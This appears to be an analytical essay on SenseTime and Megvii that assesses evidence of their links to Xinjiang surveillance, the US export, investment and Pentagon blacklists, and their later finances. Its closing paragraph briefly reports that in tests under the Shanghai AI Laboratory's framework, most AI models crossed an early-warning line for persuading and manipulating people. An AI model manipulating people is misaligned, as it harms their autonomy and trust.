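In *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse* (December 2021), the U.S. Treasury accused Shenzhen SenseTime, a wholly owned subsidiary of SenseTime, of developing programs that determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. It said the subsidiary had highlighted in its patent applications an ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks.

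Patent applications would be good evidence, since the company wrote them. But the Treasury's announcement contains no patent numbers or quotations from the applications, so readers cannot check whether Uyghurs were the subject of an invention or only one example in a list of attributes that the software could detect. Even an application devoted to recognising Uyghurs would show only that the company wanted to protect the idea, and would not be evidence of a sale.

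SenseTime rejected the accusations and said it was caught in a geopolitical dispute. Ten days after the Treasury's announcement, it told investors in its *Supplemental Prospectus* that its products were meant for "civilian and commercial uses", not military use. This has no bearing on the question of ethnicity, because a city police force is a civilian customer.

I would therefore be more confident about Megvii's ethnicity function than about SenseTime's.

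### SenseTime's ventures with surveillance companies

In November 2017, SenseTime set up Tangli Technology, a "smart policing" company, with Leon, a major supplier of surveillance technology and data analysis in Xinjiang. SenseTime held 51% of the venture and sold that stake to Leon in April 2019, the month of the New York Times report. The Financial Times, as quoted by The China Project, described the sale as the first time a major Chinese technology company had opted out of operations in Xinjiang.

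Tangli stayed in business after SenseTime sold its stake. Leon said that Tangli would continue its strategy and that its research team had mastered the key technologies. If that was true, Tangli no longer needed SenseTime as a shareholder to carry on its policing work.

Some later accounts confuse the venture with Leon, its other owner. Fortune reported in August 2021 that SenseTime had sold a stake in Leon, and in December it put that stake at 51%. The Financial Times account is more plausible because it names the venture and identifies Leon as the buyer. The difference matters because a majority stake in Leon would have made SenseTime the owner of one of Xinjiang's main surveillance suppliers.

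SenseTime also owned 49% of SenseNets, a face recognition and crowd analysis company that it had formed with NetPosa, a video processing firm. Victor Gevers, a Dutch hacker who looks for privacy breaches, found that SenseNets had left a database open on the internet for months. It contained location data and ethnicity for more than 2.6 million people in Xinjiang, about 28% of whom were Uyghurs. Gevers told Hawkins that the database was clearly for security purposes.

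Hawkins writes that SenseTime sold this stake a few months after February 2018, before Gevers's discovery, while Fortune dates the sale to 2019. The earlier date is probably right, because Hawkins also gives the size of the stake, the partner's name and SenseTime's explanation ("business considerations"). If so, SenseTime had sold its stake before the breach became public, though it may still have been a shareholder while SenseNets was collecting some of the data.

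SenseTime told Hawkins that its technology had "never been applied for any unethical practices" and denied doing business with security forces in Xinjiang. The denial could be narrowly true if SenseTime itself never signed a contract with a police force there. But it was the majority owner of Tangli for about 17 months, and Hawkins writes that Tangli provided data analysis and surveillance for Xinjiang's police. SenseTime's broader claim that its technology was not used in Xinjiang would be true only if Tangli did this work without that technology, which seems unlikely given why SenseTime and its partner set up Tangli.

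### The police app and the accusation against Megvii

The most widely reported accusation against Megvii concerned the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a data system that police in Xinjiang use to flag people for investigation. Officers use it through a phone app. In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the November 2017 version of the app and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. The researchers could study the app's code and recreate many of its screens, but they learned little about the central system because they had no password and did not connect to the police servers.

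The system works roughly as follows:

1. Officers enter details about residents, from height and blood type to political affiliation. The central system also receives data from checkpoints, from devices that record the identifying codes of nearby phones, and from cameras, some of which have face recognition.
2. The system looks for departures from what the authorities consider normal. Much of this appears to consist of simple rules. If the driver of a car is not its registered owner, for example, the system flags the case. Using a phone registered to somebody else, consuming an unusual amount of electricity or leaving one's registered area without permission can also trigger a flag.
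3. An officer receives an instruction to investigate. The app prompts the officer to ask about relatives, bank accounts and travel, and to look for any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp. The officer then reports whether the person needs further investigation.

The system can also pick people out at checkpoints by identity card, phone or face, so police can flag someone whom no camera has recognised. The app's code contains three possible responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

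Human Rights Watch traced the app to a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. In its report of 2 May 2019, it also wrote that the app used Face++, Megvii's face recognition product, to check whether a person matched the photograph on an identity document. The report included Megvii's statement, made to the organisation the day before, that it had no relationship with the IJOP.

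On 27 May Megvii contacted Human Rights Watch again to say that its access logs showed no active use of the Face++ account in the app's code. Human Rights Watch then independently confirmed that the code could not operate. It also found that the code belonged to the log-in function and not, as it had first written, to the function that checks identity documents. So even if the code had worked, it would presumably have verified the officer opening the app rather than the resident under investigation.

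In early June, Human Rights Watch corrected its original finding against Megvii. It stated that Face++ "seems not to have collaborated" in the version of the app it had examined, and it removed the company's name from its recommendations. Dai reported the change for the South China Morning Post in *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang*, and on 6 June ABC News amended *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens*, its story by Ordonez and Jung (2019).

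Megvii said it did not know why the code was in the IJOP app. According to the Press Herald, the company had licensed Face++ to CETC for online government services, such as paying bills, and for unlocking mobile devices. Bloomberg reported that Megvii also said it had granted no licence related to the IJOP app. CETC's programmers may have reused code they had for another project and never got it working, but nobody has confirmed this.

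The correction covers one version of one app. That version still has the document-checking function, but Human Rights Watch no longer names a supplier for it. The organisation did not examine the software behind Xinjiang's cameras and checkpoints, which could have come from Megvii, one of its rivals or neither. But nothing in the app is evidence against Megvii, so the case against the company has to rest mainly on the Huawei test.

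The US government later made a different mistake about the IJOP. In 2021 the US Treasury, citing press reports, wrote that the system looks exclusively for Uyghurs, based on their appearance. The New York Times had reported something very similar about police cameras elsewhere in China. Human Rights Watch found that the IJOP collects data on everyone in Xinjiang and that most of the behaviour it treats as suspicious has nothing to do with ethnicity or religion. The Treasury seems to have conflated software that classifies faces by ethnicity with a database that tracks the whole population of a region where the authorities detain Uyghurs en masse.

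### DeepID and the laboratory's method

In its December article, Fortune reports that, according to the US Commerce Department, Chinese security agencies used DeepID against Uyghurs and other minorities. The claim, if true, would connect a method from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory to the repression in Xinjiang, because DeepID, the 2014 system from Xiaoou Tang's group, used the laboratory's Joint Bayesian method.

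The claim is probably a mistake. Fortune's quotation from the department describes the campaign of repression and does not mention DeepID. Hawkins and IPVM quote the same decision, and in their quotations the department accuses companies without naming any product. By 2018 SenseTime's researchers were also testing much deeper networks, so police were probably not using the 2014 system unchanged.

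Even if some police software contained Joint Bayesian, that would not make the laboratory a participant, because the method had been public since 2012 and a company could have used it without Microsoft's knowledge.

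## US restrictions and what followed, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, three US government departments have put SenseTime and Megvii on blacklists. The Commerce Department limits what suppliers may send them, the Treasury limits who may trade their shares, and the Defense Department mostly limits what the US military may buy. The Commerce and Treasury lists affected SenseTime less than they might have, because each ended up naming a subsidiary rather than the parent company. SenseTime raised about $2.3 billion from private investors after Commerce acted, and it sold shares to the public in Hong Kong within three weeks of the Treasury's decision. Megvii has never managed to sell shares to the public, though the US restrictions are only one possible reason.

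### The export restrictions of October 2019

On 9 October 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, placed 28 Chinese parties under export restrictions in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, including the regional public security bureau and the police college. The other eight were companies: SenseTime (listed as "Sense Time"), Megvii, Yitu, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the speech recognition company iFlytek, Xiamen Meiya Pico and Yixin.

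A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on the Entity List. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a much lower standard than the one for a criminal conviction. The committee can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

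In the notice, US officials accuse the police bodies of "engaging in" abuses in Xinjiang and the companies of "enabling" them. The notice gives no facts about any single company, so it adds nothing to the public case against SenseTime or Megvii. The listing came 14 months before IPVM published the Huawei test report on Megvii's "Uyghur alert", so that publication cannot have been the basis for it, though officials may have had other evidence.

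Anyone sending an item subject to US export rules needs a licence if a listed party is the buyer, a middleman, the recipient or the end user. The requirement covers goods, software and technology, and it can apply to shipments from third countries and transfers within China. The bureau reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial.

The bureau decides the exceptions case by case. They are mainly equipment for detecting explosives or protecting people from chemical and biological agents, and some medical products. During the pandemic, a second *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (July 2020) extended the exceptions to items needed to detect, identify and treat infectious disease.

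The Entity List restricts exports to the listed companies, not purchases from them, although Fortune described it as an import ban. It does not freeze the companies' assets or stop Americans from investing in them. The export rules generally do not cover published research, so both companies could keep using ResNet and everything else Microsoft's researchers had published.

On 5 June 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security added CloudWalk, SenseNets and SenseNets' parent, NetPosa, to the Entity List (*Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*, June 2020). SenseTime had once co-owned SenseNets.

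### How SenseTime's listing shrank to one subsidiary

In the June 2020 rule, the bureau also changed SenseTime's own entry, replacing the listed name "Sense Time" with Beijing Sensetime Technology Development Co., Ltd. and making "Sense Time" an alias. SenseTime argued in its 2021 prospectus that the restrictions applied only to this Beijing subsidiary and that the rest of the group could buy American products. Its US law firm, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, supported that reading.

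Bloomberg News' *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* called this a narrow interpretation and noted that the bureau's wording seemed to bring in more company units. The rule does include the phrase "adding an additional name". But on the text alone, SenseTime has the better argument, because an alias is another name for the same party and the entry gives the Beijing company's name and address.

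It is unclear whether the government meant to list only a SenseTime subsidiary. In the same rule, the bureau replaced "Hikvision" with Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology, the parent company of that group. Officials were probably swapping brand names for formal company names, and in SenseTime's case they picked a subsidiary. Axios asked the Commerce Department about this for *Chinese tech firm sidesteps sanctions*. A spokesperson defended the listing of Beijing SenseTime and said the department kept its information under review, but neither endorsed nor rejected SenseTime's interpretation.

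Critics see a loophole. IPVM found the relevant passage in the 672-page prospectus and shared it with Axios, which reported that Beijing SenseTime owned 68 of the 100 patents the group considered material to its business. The copyright notice on SenseTime's main website named Beijing SenseTime in July 2021, but named Shanghai SenseTime by 20 August, when the company filed its prospectus.

The patent figure shows that the Beijing company was central to the group, so it is misleading to call it just one unit among many. The figure does not show that the restrictions reached 68% of SenseTime's technology, because the Entity List controls what a company receives, and a company can own a patent without receiving anything from the United States. A sister company in Shanghai could buy American servers and run the group's software on them, but it could not lawfully buy them for Beijing SenseTime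 without a licence, because the rule also covers end users.

SenseTime told investors that the listing "has not had any material adverse impact" on its business, but that it had set up export controls for the whole group.

### The Treasury's list and the Hong Kong share sale

On 10 December 2021, when SenseTime was about to price its shares, the U.S. Treasury put SenseTime Group Limited on the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List (NS-CMIC List). Besides military companies, the presidential order behind the list covers companies in China's surveillance technology sector and the companies that own them. The Treasury listed SenseTime Group Limited on surveillance grounds, as the owner of Shenzhen SenseTime, the subsidiary with the disputed patent applications.

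US persons may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of a company on the NS-CMIC List, but they may still do other business with it. This is much milder than the freeze the Treasury placed the same day on the US assets of two senior officials in Xinjiang. A freeze also extends automatically to any company at least half owned by parties whose assets are frozen, while the NS-CMIC restrictions do not extend to companies through ownership.

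The ban named SenseTime Group Limited, which SenseTime (2021) identifies as the wholly owned Hong Kong subsidiary of SenseTime Group Inc., the Cayman Islands company that was selling shares. According to the *Amendments to the Prospectus* (2021), the subsidiary had no publicly traded securities and no plans to issue any, so there was nothing for the ban to cover. SenseTime's lawyers concluded that Americans could legally buy the parent's shares.

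Despite this advice, SenseTime postponed the sale, then reopened it on 20 December without American investors, citing the "dynamic and evolving nature" of US rules. The original terms had allowed large American institutions to take part. The company also warned that the Treasury might list the parent later, and that existing American shareholders might sell.

The shares began trading in Hong Kong on 30 December, 13 days later than first planned. The Treasury's decision delayed the sale and removed a group of potential buyers, but it did not reduce the size of the offer. In both versions of the prospectus, SenseTime offered 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 each, worth roughly $740 million to $770 million. People familiar with the plans had told Bloomberg News in August that the sale could raise at least $2 billion, so SenseTime had already scaled back the sale before the Treasury acted.

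Chinese investors also made the American buyers easier to replace. The Standard's *SenseTime sale on hold amid US ban* reports that nine cornerstone investors had committed to buying $450 million of shares before the postponement, including the Mixed Ownership Reform Fund and the Shanghai AI Fund.

### Megvii, Yitu, CloudWalk and the Pentagon's list

Six days after listing SenseTime's subsidiary, the Treasury added Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk to the NS-CMIC List. None of the three had publicly traded shares at the time, so the listing had little immediate effect and mattered more as a warning to anyone hoping to sell a stake in them to Americans after a future share sale.

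The Defense Department keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. The department added Megvii in January 2024 and removed it a year later, in the revision that added SenseTime, Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The list does not itself ban trade or private investment, but other laws stop the Pentagon from contracting with the companies on it. Liu (2026) reports in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* that legal experts also see damage to the companies' reputations and a risk of tighter investment limits later.

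In June 2026 the list grew from 134 entities to 188. Liu's article focuses on the additions, such as Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, and does not make clear whether SenseTime is still listed.

| Date | Department | Companies | Main legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2019 | Commerce | "Sense Time", Megvii, Yitu | Suppliers need a licence for items under US export rules |
| June 2020 | Commerce | CloudWalk added; SenseTime entry changed to Beijing SenseTime | Same |
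| 10 December 2021 | Treasury | SenseTime Group Limited | US persons may not trade its public securities |
| 16 December 2021 | Treasury | Megvii, Yitu, CloudWalk | Same |
| January 2024 | Defense | Megvii, removed in January 2025 | Limits on Pentagon contracts |
| January 2025 | Defense | SenseTime | Same |

### What the Affiliates Rule would change

In September 2025 the Commerce Department introduced the Affiliates Rule to try to stop companies from avoiding the Entity List through subsidiaries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the rule automatically extends the restrictions on listed parties to any company they own by at least 50%. It counts indirect ownership and adds together the stakes of different listed owners, so it covers a business owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another.

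The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. The bureau had estimated that the first suspension would spare exporters 245 licence applications across all listed parties. That number may understate the rule's reach, because many suppliers would drop a sale rather than apply for a licence they expected the bureau to refuse.

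The rule would do little about SenseTime because it extends restrictions from a listed company to the companies it owns, not to its owners. The prospectus chapter on the group's structure shows that the Cayman Islands parent owns the Hong Kong company, which took over Beijing SenseTime in 2015. Of the three, only Beijing SenseTime, at the bottom of the chain, is on the Entity List.

| Company, as of 2021 | Would the Affiliates Rule reach it? |
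| --- | --- |
| SenseTime Group Inc. (Cayman Islands), the parent | No. It owns Beijing SenseTime indirectly and does not belong to it |
| SenseTime Group Limited (Hong Kong) | No, for the same reason |
| Shanghai SenseTime and Shenzhen SenseTime | Probably not. They are foreign-owned sister companies |
| Two Shanghai companies that the group controls by contract | Not because of the contracts, since the rule counts ownership |
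| Any company at least half owned by Beijing SenseTime | Yes |

The Hong Kong company's place on the Treasury's NS-CMIC List does not trigger the Affiliates Rule, because that list is not the Entity List. If the Commerce Department put the Cayman Islands parent on the Entity List, the rule would cover every subsidiary in the table, though perhaps not the two companies controlled by contract. Unless that happens, the rule covers Beijing SenseTime's subsidiaries but does not close the gap that the company's lawyers described.

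### What the restrictions cost the companies

The Entity List does not seem to have deterred investors. SenseTime's prospectus lists twelve rounds of private funding. The last round before the company was added to the Entity List, in March 2019, valued it at $7.6 billion. The next two, in July and September 2020, valued it at $10.1 billion and $13.0 billion. Those two rounds raised $2.3 billion, or 44% of all the private money it had raised. The Wire China (2020) had reported in May 2020 that being on the Entity List changed less for SenseTime than readers might expect.

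SenseTime's sales also held up. Revenue grew by 14% in 2020, helped by pandemic demand for systems that could check temperatures and recognise people in masks, and reached 4.70 billion yuan in 2021. According to the company's *Annual Report 2025*, revenue then fell by 28% over two years, to 3.41 billion yuan, before recovering to a record 5.01 billion in 2025.

SenseTime's revenue began to fall just after the Treasury's decision, but a ban on trading shares does not stop a Chinese city from buying software. The export restrictions may have raised the company's costs, but they are a poor explanation for the drop in sales, because they took effect in 2019, when revenue was still growing, and the drop started more than two years later.

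SenseTime's accounts show other problems. In 2024 it wrote off 781 million yuan, mostly because customers were slow to pay or might never pay. It also spent 4.13 billion yuan on research and development, more than its entire revenue, which would cause a loss with or without sanctions. According to Quartz, SenseTime also warned in its share sale filing that it could face fines and suspended operations if it failed to comply with Chinese data rules.

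Megvii's difficulties began with its first attempt to list in Hong Kong, in August 2019, two months before the Entity List decision. Fortune reports that a public outcry stopped the sale. Megvii then applied in Shanghai in 2021 and withdrew in November 2024. Yitu abandoned its own Shanghai application in 2021. But CloudWalk, which was on the same Commerce and Treasury lists as Megvii and Yitu, went public in Shanghai in May 2022, so the US restrictions did not rule out a Chinese listing. They could still have hurt Megvii by shrinking the pool of investors, particularly in Hong Kong, where foreign money matters more.

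### SenseTime's turn to generative AI and Chinese chips

SenseTime's main business is now generative AI, which produces text, images and video and brought in 72.4% of the company's revenue in 2025. Computer vision brought in 21.6%, or 1.08 billion yuan, which is less than the Smart City business alone had earned in 2020. SenseTime has a smaller surveillance business than before, but it still sells SenseFoundry, its software for city authorities, and has been rebuilding it around newer AI models.

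The new business also earns less gross profit per yuan of sales. SenseTime's gross profit fell from 70% of revenue in 2021 to 41% in 2025. The company now rents out computing power and runs large models for customers, which requires a lot of hardware.

In the first half of 2026, SenseTime reported a net profit of 617 million yuan, its first since listing. According to its *Interim Results Announcement* (2026), much of this came from a rise in the value of its stakes in other AI companies. Its adjusted result, which is closer to that of its everyday business, was a loss of 386 million yuan, down from 1.18 billion yuan a year earlier.

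Sanctions are a more convincing explanation for SenseTime's choice of chips. The company works with more than a dozen Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon, and trained one of its models entirely on Chinese hardware. It has also set up a cluster of Chinese chips in Saudi Arabia and is helping to build another in Hong Kong.

The Entity List only partly explains SenseTime's move toward Chinese chips. The company began developing its own AI chip in 2018, the year before it was put on the list. Since October 2022, separate US rules have restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to all of China, so SenseTime would have needed alternatives even if it had never been listed. It also hasn't switched completely. In its 2026 results, SenseTime describes using "domestic and advanced compute" together, and "advanced" probably refers to foreign chips. Its annual report also includes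 test results on the A800, a chip that the American company Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

### Where the people went

Yang Fan, the SenseTime co-founder who came directly from Microsoft, was still an executive director when the company published its 2025 annual report, as were Xu Li, Wang Xiaogang and Lin Dahua.

Other staff left to start companies. The best known is MiniMax, which develops large language models. Yan Junjie, a former SenseTime vice-president, founded it in 2021, and it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. SenseTime has also been turning parts of its business into separate companies with outside investors, and in August 2025 it stopped counting its self-driving unit as a subsidiary.

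Yin Qi, the Megvii co-founder who had interned at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, became chairman of the vehicle technology company Qianli Technology in 2024. In January 2026 he became chairman of StepFun, which develops language models and competes with MiniMax.

Xiaoou Tang was director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, when he died in 2023. The institute has since become one of China's more active publishers of AI safety research. In 2025 it released a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, written with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. For dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception, the framework sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings. In the first tests under the framework, no model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people.
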